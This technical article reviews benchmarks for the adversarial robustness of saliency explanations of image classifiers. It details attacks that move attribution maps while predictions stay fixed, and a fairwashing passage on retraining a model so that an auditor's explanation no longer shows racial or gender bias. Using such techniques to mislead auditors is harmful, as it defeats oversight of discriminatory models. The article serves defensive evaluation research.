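# Benchmarks for the Adversarial Robustness of Saliency Explanations

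## Saliency maps and the ways they can be manipulated

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a grid of scores for how much each part of an image mattered to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes such as "dog" or "fire engine". An explanation method is the procedure that computes the map from a classifier and an image. Software usually displays the map as a coloured overlay, bright where the scores are high. Developers use these maps to find faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives an example from the Pascal VOC 2007 image collection. Some of the collection's horse photographs carried a watermark, and explanations revealed that the watermark had become a cue for the class.

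A barely visible change to the image, or retraining the classifier, can move the bright region of a saliency map without changing the classifier's predictions. A benchmark for adversarial robustness applies these manipulations to several explanation methods and measures how far each method's maps move.

Gradient-based explanations of models date from 2010. Researchers had published all the main methods described below by 2017, and attacks soon followed. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods, which altered images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the model's weights instead. Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey covers more than 50 papers.

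### From logits to maps

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes one raw score $z_c(x)$ for each class $c$. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits are 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and there are no other classes, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

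Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that explanation methods conventionally work on the logit, before softmax. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, allow either the logit or the probability. The choice matters to a benchmark because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a model can add the same amount to every logit without changing the probabilities. If that amount varies from image to image, though, the gradient of each logit changes, and the map may change too.

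The simplest method is the input gradient,

$$\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the logit would rise if pixel $i$ grew slightly brighter. In a linear model this is just the weight on the pixel. Many implementations take the absolute value and keep the largest of the three colour channels. In deep networks the result tends to look like scattered noise, and it can also miss features that plainly matter. Nielsen and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 lifts the output from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ the function is flat and the gradient is zero.

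Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's logit.

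SmoothGrad attacks the noise instead. It adds random noise to the image, typically about 50 times over, and averages the maps of the noisy copies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial z_c(x+\varepsilon_m)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and shares its value out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule neuron $j$ receives

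$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is its activation, $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ the relevance already assigned to $k$. If a neuron with relevance 6 got contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below, those two receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator for stability and use different rules at different depths.

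Grad-CAM works on a convolutional network, which turns an image into a stack of small grids named feature maps. Each feature map $A^k$ records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes a late layer, gives each feature map a channel weight, and adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

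Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, so $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of channel $k$ on the logit. The software then enlarges the coarse map $M^c$ to the size of the image. Grad-CAM generalises the older class activation map (CAM). CAM used the weights of the network's final layer in place of $\alpha_k^c$, so it required a network that averages each feature map just before the output. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and easy to read. Noppel counted 36,871 citations of the Grad-CAM paper in February 2026, and gives this popularity as a reason to study the method's weaknesses.

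Each of these methods involves choices that are not visible in the finished map, such as the baseline in Integrated Gradients or the propagation rules in LRP. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no method is free of assumptions. They cite Krishna and others, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, with no attacker involved. A benchmark therefore has to compare each method's manipulated map with that same method's map before the attack, because another method's map cannot serve as the correct answer.

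### A map that moves while the class does not

For example, a network's last layer might have two 3 × 3 channels that matter for "dog". On one photograph, channel 1 is 9 in the centre cell, where the dog is, and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 is 9 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. The network averages each channel, which gives 1 for both, and multiplies each average by a weight.

Suppose the original weights are 2 and 0. The logit for "dog" is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. Each cell of channel 1 affects the logit at a rate of 2/9, so Grad-CAM's channel weights are 2/9 and 0, and the map has a 2 in the centre. Swapping the original weights moves the 2 in the map to the corner, but the logit is still 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2, and the probability of "dog" stays at 0.73 if the logit for "cat" stays at 1.

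| Original weights (2, 0) | Swapped weights (0, 2) |
|:---:|:---:|
| 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 |
| 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

The trick works on this photograph because the two channels happen to have the same average. To make it work on all photographs, an attacker would have to train channel 2 so that its average matches channel 1's on every one.

This is a model manipulation: a change to the model's weights that alters the maps of unmodified images. An input manipulation reaches the same end with the model left as it is. Suppose the network gives both channels a weight of 2, and the clean photograph activates only channel 1. A slight change to the pixels that silences channel 1 in the centre and activates channel 2 in the corner also keeps the logit at 2 and moves the map. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek, with $f$ for the model and $g$ for the explanation, an input manipulation replaces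 $x$ with $x'$ such that

$$g(f,x) \neq g(f,x') \quad\text{and}\quad f(x)\approx f(x'),$$

while a model manipulation replaces $f$ with $f'$ such that, for every image $x$ in the data,

$$g(f,x)\neq g(f',x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x)\approx f'(x).$$

An attacker who manipulates inputs has to alter each image separately, whereas one who manipulates the model retrains it once, and the altered maps then appear even on images the attacker has never had access to. Noppel describes backdoors, which combine the two approaches. The retrained model gives normal maps and correct predictions until a particular pattern appears in the image.

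Heo and colleagues divide model manipulations by what the false map shows. Passive fooling makes maps uninformative, and they define three versions of it. The first makes every map highlight a fixed region, such as the border of the image, the second lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and the third moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. Active fooling makes maps highlight a specific wrong object. Using pictures that contain both an elephant and a fire engine, they train the model so that the map for "elephant" highlights the fire engine and vice versa. Viewers may well grow suspicious if every map highlights the border, whereas a map that highlights the wrong object gives them a false but coherent explanation.

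### Why the predictions have to stay fixed

Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "labrador" covers the dog and the map for "tabby cat" covers the cat. If a manipulation changed the prediction from labrador to tabby cat, the map should move from the dog to the cat. Noppel describes this as a change of question, from "why is this a dog?" to "why is this a cat?". A benchmark that counted the shift as a failure would penalize a method for working correctly. Nielsen and colleagues therefore expect a good map to remain stable under small changes that don't affect the decision, and to change clearly when an attack alters it.

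People cannot confidently tell from an unexpected map whether the explanation is faulty or the model is flawed, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. Holding the predictions fixed rules out the most obvious legitimate reason for a map to change, which is that the predictions changed. But a retrained model may reach the same predictions from different evidence, which is also a legitimate reason for the map to change, and faithfulness tests are designed to check for that.

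"Fixed" also needs a definition. Noppel distinguishes accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly, from agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same class. Two models that are each 75 per cent accurate can disagree on half of all images if their errors never coincide. Noppel considers accuracy the more reasonable criterion for most attackers, but would use agreement where an attacker replaces a model already in service. A benchmark designer, unlike either attacker, has both models and compares their maps image by image, so only agreement is suitable.

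The designer must also say which class the map explains. Heo and colleagues use the true class of each image in their passive attacks, while Noppel uses the predicted class, which differs from the true class when the classifier is wrong.

### Who the attacker is

The designer of a benchmark first has to decide who the attacker is and what they can access. The most thorough guide to the options is Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 paper *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), which sorts published attacks by access, goal and type of target. It has three levels of access (the input, the model and the whole system), and Noppel's thesis adds the training data as a fourth.

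| What the attacker can change | Who that might be | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Someone who submits or intercepts images | The change must be too small to notice, or confined to a patch |
| The training data | A supplier of data | Altered examples must stay close to the originals |
| The model | A developer, or a firm that trains models for others | Accuracy or agreement must hold up |
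| The whole system | The operator who supplies both predictions and explanations | Accuracy or agreement must hold up |

The access described in one row does not necessarily include the access in another. For example, an operator can overwrite any output of the system but cannot change someone else's training data. The attacks also differ in maturity. A master's student supervised by Noppel altered a model's explanations by poisoning only its training data, but had to alter every training batch, and a different graphics card or batch order was enough to make the attack fail. We would learn little about the explanation methods from a benchmark based on such a fragile attack. For now, the practical choices for a benchmark are attacks that manipulate images or model weights.

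An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. They may know the model's weights, its architecture, the explanation method and that method's settings, or only some of these. An attacker who knows which method the viewer will use can optimise against it, which is a harder test than attacking a different method and hoping the effect carries over.

An attacker can aim to alter or preserve the prediction, and likewise the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three kinds of attack by these goals. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but keeps the map looking normal, so that nobody notices. A dual attack changes both. A prediction-preserving attack changes the map but keeps the prediction, and a benchmark of saliency maps needs this kind for the reasons above.

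They also classify attacks by how the attacker picks the false map. A targeted attack uses one fixed target for all images, such as a glowing border. In an untargeted attack, any map far from the original will do. A semi-targeted attack computes a separate target for each image from its original map. These categories are separate from Heo and colleagues' distinction between passive and active fooling. Lighting the border is passive and targeted, lowering the top pixels is passive and untargeted, and swapping the elephant with the fire engine is active and semi-targeted. A report that mentions only "passive fooling" therefore doesn't show how hard the attack was, since producing a set map and producing any map far from the original are different tasks.

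### What "robust" can mean

Papers also define robustness differently. Noppel builds a hierarchy of robustness notions from restrictions and constraints. A restriction selects which pairs of images to compare, such as only those that lie close together or only those with the same predicted class. A constraint then requires the maps of each pair to be identical, to differ by at most a set amount, or to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the images (Lipschitz continuity).

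A common combination asks that nearby images with the same prediction have similar maps. With $F$ for the predicted class, $h$ for the map and $d$ for a distance, it reads:

$$d(x,x')\le\delta \ \text{ and }\ F(x)=F(x') \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Some notions of robustness imply others. If the maps of two images never differ by more than $K$ times the distance between the images, then the map of any image within a radius $\delta$ of the original differs from the original's map by at most $K\delta$. A method with $K = 3$ therefore meets the similarity requirement at $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The reverse does not follow, because maps can stay within 0.3 of the original map and still change abruptly between neighbouring images. The strictest notions, such as requiring a single map for all images of a class, are too strict to be useful. Robustness around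 one image is also weaker than robustness everywhere, and in general does not imply it.

The hierarchy is useful partly because researchers use terms inconsistently. Noppel found that Wang and others use "attributional robustness" for the Lipschitz notion, while Ivankay and others use it for the similarity notion with nearby images of the same class. Two benchmarks could therefore report scores for "attributional robustness" but measure different properties.

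The notions can also conflict. Maps that hardly change are a good defence against an attacker who wants to alter them, but they help an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants to change the prediction without changing the map. A robustness score therefore always measures robustness to a particular kind of attacker.

All of Noppel's definitions compare two images under one model. For model manipulation the natural counterpart compares two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, on one image:

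$$F_\theta(x)=F_{\theta'}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(h_\theta(x),h_{\theta'}(x)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

This requirement is much stronger, since $\theta'$ may be any model that gives the same answers. Anders and colleagues prove that the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one form of LRP cannot meet it in the worst case. If real data lie on a low-dimensional surface in the input space, then for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on the data and almost any chosen maps. For these methods, a benchmark of model manipulation can therefore measure how easily an attacker with limited resources finds such a model, and how much accuracy it loses, rather than test whether one exists.

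### The developer and the auditor

To motivate their work, Heo and colleagues describe a hypothetical income prediction system that regulators check for accuracy and fairness. The regulators test accuracy on held-out data, and they test fairness by using an explanation method to see whether the model relies on race. The developer finds that it does, but instead of fixing the model, retrains it so that the explanation no longer shows the bias. The regulators never see the original model, so they cannot compare the two. Heo and colleagues did this with a neural network and the Adult income dataset. LRP at first gave high scores to race and sex. They then retrained the network with a penalty that pushed those two scores towards zero. Accuracy was essentially unchanged, and the explanation no longer showed the bias.

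Anders and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a bank scores loan applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A function then converts the score into a probability of getting the loan. At an income of 1, in scaled units, a man scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and a woman −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.31. The input gradient is the pair of weights, so gender accounts for 90 per cent of it and the discrimination is easy to see.

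The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. For the same man, the score is 0.9 + 400.1 − 400 = 1.0, as before. Gender now makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the gradient, and the loan decisions appear to depend only on financial features.

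The manipulated model discriminates exactly as much as the original. An auditor who ignored the explanation and changed the gender entry would see the man's probability fall from 0.73 to 0.31 in both versions. A taxes entry of 0.39 instead of 0.4 would raise the score from 1 to 11 and reveal the manipulation. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. With images, the auditor has no single entry to change and so relies heavily on the map.

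The attacker here is a developer who controls the weights, knows which explanation method the auditor will use, and must keep the predictions intact. An operator who controls the whole system can deceive the auditor more easily. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) leave the unfair model unchanged and search for a simple list of rules that closely imitates its decisions while being considerably less unfair. The operator then presents these rules as the explanation. No improvement to saliency methods would stop this, because the explanation does not come from the model that makes the decisions. A saliency benchmark can therefore simulate the dishonest developer's attack but not the operator's.

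### Four questions for a benchmark

There is no common standard for running such a test. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on metrics for explanations, which they sorted into 41 groups, and describe the field as lacking agreed protocols. Under any protocol, a reader needs answers to four questions to interpret the scores.

- **What was held fixed?** The predictions should match on individual images, and not just in overall accuracy. Retraining of any kind may also shift the maps a little, so the designer needs to know how much of the shift comes from the attack.
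- **Do the manipulated maps look real?** In the 3 × 3 example a single lit corner would fool nobody who saw it on every photograph. A dishonest developer would want false maps that are about as spread out as genuine ones, which is the purpose of the false targets known as SHAMs (Salience-Hoax Activation Maps).
- **How did the designer measure the change?** If the measure is whether the brightest cell is still the same, a move to the neighbouring cell and a move across the whole image get the same score of zero.
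- **Did each method face an equally strong attack?** Heo and colleagues found that models trained to fool LRP usually gave altered Grad-CAM maps as well, while models trained to fool Grad-CAM had less effect on LRP. A table based only on the Grad-CAM attack would make LRP look robust, though a direct attack on LRP also succeeds.

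## Building manipulations of the input image

To find an input manipulation, an attacker can solve an optimisation problem. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, set it out as follows, and later attacks mostly vary its parts:

$$\max_{x'}\; D\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\delta,\;\; F(x')=F(x)$$

As before, $h$ is the map, $F$ is the predicted class, and $D$ measures how much the map has changed. The expression $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and its limit $\delta$ is the perturbation budget.

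### The procedure

1. **Choose a budget.** Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108.
2. **Choose a loss on the map.** This is the quantity $D$, for example the amount of score that has left the 1,000 pixels that originally ranked highest.
3. **Follow its gradient.** The attack computes how $D$ responds to each pixel value and moves every value by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that raises $D$:
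$$x^{(p)} = x^{(p-1)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D\big)$$
4. **Project back into the budget.** A value that has drifted to 108.5 goes back to 108, and no value may leave the range from 0 to 255.
5. **Check the class.** The attack rejects any image that the model now puts in a different class. Among the rest it keeps the one with the largest $D$.

Attacks differ in how they keep the predicted class unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues let the run pass through images of other classes and pick the best valid image at the end. A stricter attack immediately undoes any step that changes the class. It must then shrink the step or change the loss, because the same gradient would otherwise produce the same step again. A third option is to penalize any change in the model's output, which keeps the run away from class boundaries.

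### Why ReLU networks need a smooth stand-in

Step 3 fails on the most common kind of network. Consider a model with two pixels and the score

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

which is simply the larger of the two values. At (1.00, 0.99) the score is 1.00 and the input gradient is (1, 0), so the map gives all the credit to the first pixel. At (0.99, 1.00) the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). A change of 0.01 per pixel has moved the entire map.

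An attack that starts at (1.00, 0.99) cannot find this by following gradients. The map is (1, 0) at every point where $x_1$ is larger, so a tiny change to either pixel does not affect it, and the signed step is zero. Sarpong and Commey write that in a ReLU network the prediction is piecewise linear but the attribution is piecewise constant. The map is a first derivative of the network, so following its gradient requires second derivatives, and ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist.

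Ghorbani and colleagues get round this by replacing ReLU, during the attack only, with a smooth function called softplus. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, do the same:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely softplus approximates ReLU. With $\beta=100$, the map at (1.00, 0.99) becomes (0.73, 0.27), and its first entry now changes at a rate of 19.7 per unit of $x_1$. The attacker can therefore compute which way to change the input, which is to lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$. One signed step of 0.01 moves the input to (0.99, 1.00). When the attacker feeds this image to the original ReLU network, the map is completely flipped.

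The choice of $\beta$ is a compromise. At $\beta=1000$ the rate in the example drops from 19.7 to 0.05, because the curve is nearly straight except right at the kink. If $\beta$ is too small, the softplus network's maps differ from those of the original network, and an image that fools the softplus network may not fool the original. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during each run, which gave slightly better results than a constant value. For DenseNet-121 they had to raise it from 30 to 300.

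Explanation methods depend on the softplus substitution to different degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues saw no speed-up from raising $\beta$ for LRP, whose rules do not explicitly involve the second derivative. Grad-CAM maps contain the feature maps themselves, which vary with the image even where the gradient is constant. An attack on Grad-CAM therefore has a usable gradient without softplus, although that gradient would not account for changes in the channel weights.

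If the experimenter forgets the substitution, the software returns a gradient of zero without an error message. The attack then leaves the image unchanged, and plain gradient maps wrongly appear perfectly robust in the benchmark.

### Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's three attacks

The three attacks use the procedure above with different losses. All use maps scaled to sum to one, so only the relative importance of pixels matters.

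- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from where it was.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker has chosen.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They used budgets that let each pixel value change by up to 8, and ran 300 steps of 0.5. A pixel value can reach a limit of 8 in 16 steps, leaving many steps to reverse direction. They attacked the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. The attacks changed none of the predicted labels and barely affected the model's confidence. The top-k and mass-centre attacks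 did about equal damage by the numerical scores, but the mass-centre attack changed the explanations more visibly. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

There are no averages for the targeted attack because someone has to choose a region for every image. In the published example, the model correctly recognises a trailer truck, and the attack moves the bright part of the saliency map to a cloud above it.

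As a control in the same experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues shifted every pixel value up or down by 8 at random. For all three methods, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed among the top 1,000 on average. The deliberate attacks did far more damage, but reporting that "overlap fell to 25 per cent" in a benchmark without a noise baseline would credit the attack with a drop that random noise can nearly produce.

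To explain why small changes matter so much, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient by $Hu$, where $u$ is the change to the image and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. For a model with a single neuron, $S=g(w\cdot x)$, the relative change in each pixel's score is

$$(w\cdot u)\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

Suppose the image has 224 × 224 pixels with weights of equal magnitude, and $w$ has length one. If the change $u$ moves every pixel by $\delta$ in the direction of its weight, then $w\cdot u$ is $224\delta$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and $w\cdot u$ is typically about $\delta$ in magnitude. An attacker can therefore change $w\cdot u$ much more than random noise with the same change per pixel, and the advantage grows with the size of the image.

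The one-neuron model is limited as an explanation, however, because every pixel's score changes by the same factor, so a map scaled to sum to one would not change at all. The direction that changes the scores fastest also changes the prediction fastest. Deeper networks have neither restriction. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions in a real network and found that they can be perpendicular, which is why an attack can change the map without changing the label.

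### Matching a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues set a harder task. Their attacker picks a complete target map $h^t$, with a score for every pixel, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the model's whole output, not just the top class, close to what it was. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In one example, the target is a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated", and the manipulated photograph's map shows that sentence.

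The loss weights the map term by $10^{11}$ and the output term by $10^6$. The map term needs the larger weight because a map that sums to one over 50,176 pixels has an average score of about 0.00002, which makes the squared differences around a ten-billionth. Anyone who reuses the loss with maps on another scale has to set the weights again.

For each of six explanation methods, including LRP and Integrated Gradients, Dombrowski and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. They computed the saliency map of one photograph and altered the other until its map matched the first. On VGG-16, this took 1,500 steps for most methods. All the manipulated images kept their predicted class, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks and on the small CIFAR-10 images.

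The loss does not limit how much the image can change. The optimization starts from the original image and tends to stay close to it, and the researchers measured afterwards how similar the result was to the original. This is enough to show that such images exist, but a benchmark that compares methods needs a fixed limit. Otherwise, one method may look robust only because the attack on it made smaller changes.

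### The argument from curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to the shape of the network's function. All images with the same score for a class form a surface, like a contour line on a map. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. To keep the score unchanged, an attacker has to move along the surface, so the gradient turns only as fast as the surface bends. In the two-pixel example, the contour for a score of 1 is an L with its corner at (1, 1). The two images lie on either side of the corner, so their gradients are at right angles to each other.

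For a softplus network, with the gradient scaled to length one, they prove that

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_S(x,x')\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_S(x,x').$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near the image, $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two images that look the same may be far apart along it. The bound also grows in proportion to $\beta$, and ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so the theorem gives no finite bound for ReLU networks.

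This suggests computing the map on a softplus copy of the network with $\beta$ around 1, as a defence, and still using the original network for predictions. In the two-pixel example with $\beta=1$, the map would go from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025), a change too small to notice. But the map would also give very little information about which pixel the original model used. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for SmoothGrad on any network with a bounded output. If the output never exceeds $F_{\max}$ in size, the map changes by at most $2F_{\max}/\sigma^2$ times the distance between the images, so doubling the noise $\sigma$ cuts the bound to a quarter.

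### Attacks that need less access

All the attacks described so far require the model's weights, but the one in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) does not. The attacker sees only the model's output and the explanation map for each submitted image. The attack makes many noisy copies of the current image, checks which ones have explanation maps closer to the target map, and moves the image in the average direction of those copies. It never differentiates the network, so it doesn't need softplus. But it can take up to 50,000 queries per image, and the system must return an explanation map for each one.

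A newer black-box attack, eXIAA, takes a single step. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, present it as the first to work without access to the model, which overlooks the 2022 attack, but it is much cheaper. It borrows from the explanation of a rival class:

1. The attacker looks up the model's second choice for the image. For a photograph of a dog this might be "cat".
2. From a collection of cat pictures, the attacker takes the one that the model classifies most confidently, and computes its map.
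3. The attacker selects the top share $k$ of the positively scored values in that map and blends the cat picture's values at those positions into the dog photograph, with weight $\alpha$.

If a pixel's value is 100 in the dog picture and 200 in the cat picture, $\alpha=0.06$ changes the value in the dog picture to 106. The largest possible change is 255$\alpha$, or about 8 for the smallest $\alpha$ in the study (0.03) and 38 for the largest (0.15).

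Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with random noise on ImageNet. The table gives the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference images, at $\alpha=0.03$. Each figure is the total change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total score. If all of the score moved to other pixels and the total stayed the same, the figure would be 200%.

| Network | Share $k$ | eXIAA | Noise |
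|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 67.4 | 53.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 25.9 | 11.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 71.9 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80% | 120.5 | 59.0 |

On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the attack is about twice as strong as noise. On the convolutional network ResNet-18, it is barely stronger than noise until $k$ is large, and at 1 per cent it is weaker. The model's confidence in its original class changed by less than 3 percentage points in all these cases, but by up to 17 points on ResNet-18 at the highest settings. The procedure has no step that rejects an image whose class has changed, so a benchmark would have to add one.

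*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025) presents a colour-based attack in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own images and send only the updated weights to a central server. The attack shifts an image's hue, rescales its colour channels and changes its brightness and contrast. It tries a grid of settings, discards those that change the predicted class, and keeps the one whose Grad-CAM map is least like the original image's map. The attacker does have the model's weights, but the grid search doesn't need second derivatives either.

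They measured the damage by structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical maps. For Grad-CAM on the network MobileNet, similarity fell to between 0.43 and 0.50 on four image collections, and every prediction stayed the same. They also report 0.22 for plain gradient maps, 0.32 for DeepLIFT and 0.51 for Integrated Gradients, again with predictions unchanged. The low score of 0.22 is hard to interpret because random noise alone disturbs gradient maps considerably.

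These changes are also much larger than those in the earlier attacks. Rescaling a channel by 1.5, the maximum in the search, turns a value of 160 into 240. Riya and colleagues argue that the size matters little in their setting because the server never sees the participants' images. Their attacker then trains on the altered images, which gradually changes the shared model's maps of clean images, so the full attack also manipulates the model. A benchmark of input manipulations should treat the colour changes as a separate category rather than compare them with a budget of 8.

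Some attacks also target models that combine images and text. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes X-Shift as a "grey-box" attack, although it uses the model's gradients. X-Shift targets CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and moves the saliency map towards a concept such as "ground". With a budget of 4 and 400 steps, it cut the overlap of the highest-scoring patches to 0.23 for a picture of an airplane without changing the label. Ordinary attacks on the prediction, with a budget of 128, cut the overlap to between 0.15 and 0.20, but all of them changed the label. Without the check that the label stays the same, they would have ranked as stronger attacks on explanations than X-Shift.

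### What the settings do to the result

Wang and colleagues ran their attacks with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and used the area under the resulting curve as the measure, with budgets on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts equally. This avoids relying on a single budget that happens to suit one method. A designer should still publish the result at each budget, since two methods can have the same area if one resists small changes and the other resists large ones.

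A targeted attack alters an image so that its saliency map resembles a chosen target, such as making a dog's map look like a cat's. If the attack fails, the map may have stayed close to the original or changed into something else. When Dombrowski and colleagues attacked smoothed maps directly, they judged robustness by how far the resulting map remained from the target. This distance shows how well a method resists being manipulated into producing a chosen map. Testing whether the map was stable also requires measuring its distance from the original.

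The choice of loss also matters, and it may not have the effect its designer expects. Babadi and Karimipour tested X-Shift with parts of its loss removed. They write that the prediction terms alone barely moved the map, but in their table those terms alone moved it most. Overlap fell to 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full loss and 0.82 for only the term meant to move the map. That last term raises the similarity between patches and a caption, which doesn't necessarily change which patches rank highest.

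The number of steps is the easiest setting to get wrong without noticing. Fifty steps of 0.1 can change a pixel value by at most 5, so an attack with a budget of 8 could never use all of it. Even with large enough steps, a short run may stop well before the map has finished changing. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps, Wang and colleagues 50, and Dombrowski and colleagues up to 4,000 for AlexNet.

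A method can look more robust simply because the attack on it ran for fewer steps. Dombrowski and colleagues report that softplus smoothing makes all six of their methods harder to manipulate. But their attacks ran for 1,500 steps on five of the six original methods and for 500 or fewer on five of the six smoothed ones. Smooth maps may well need fewer steps, and the theorem gives an independent reason to expect some improvement, but the comparison would be more convincing if each attack had run until further steps made no difference.

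In attacks on predictions, this problem is called *gradient masking*. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), it occurs when a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but leaves the vulnerability in place, which creates a false sense of security. ReLU has this effect on attacks against gradient maps. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) lists two warning signs: a one-step attack that does as well as an iterative one, and a black-box attack that does as well as one with full access. Both also apply to attacks on explanations. If eXIAA changed a method's maps more than 300 gradient steps did at the same budget, the likely reason would be a failure of the gradient attack. The absence of both signs doesn't rule out gradient masking, because the list is incomplete.

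Some sensitivity measures use random sampling, which is weaker still. They try random images near the original and record the largest change in the map. Wang and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs have so many dimensions that this sampling may easily miss the images an attacker would find.

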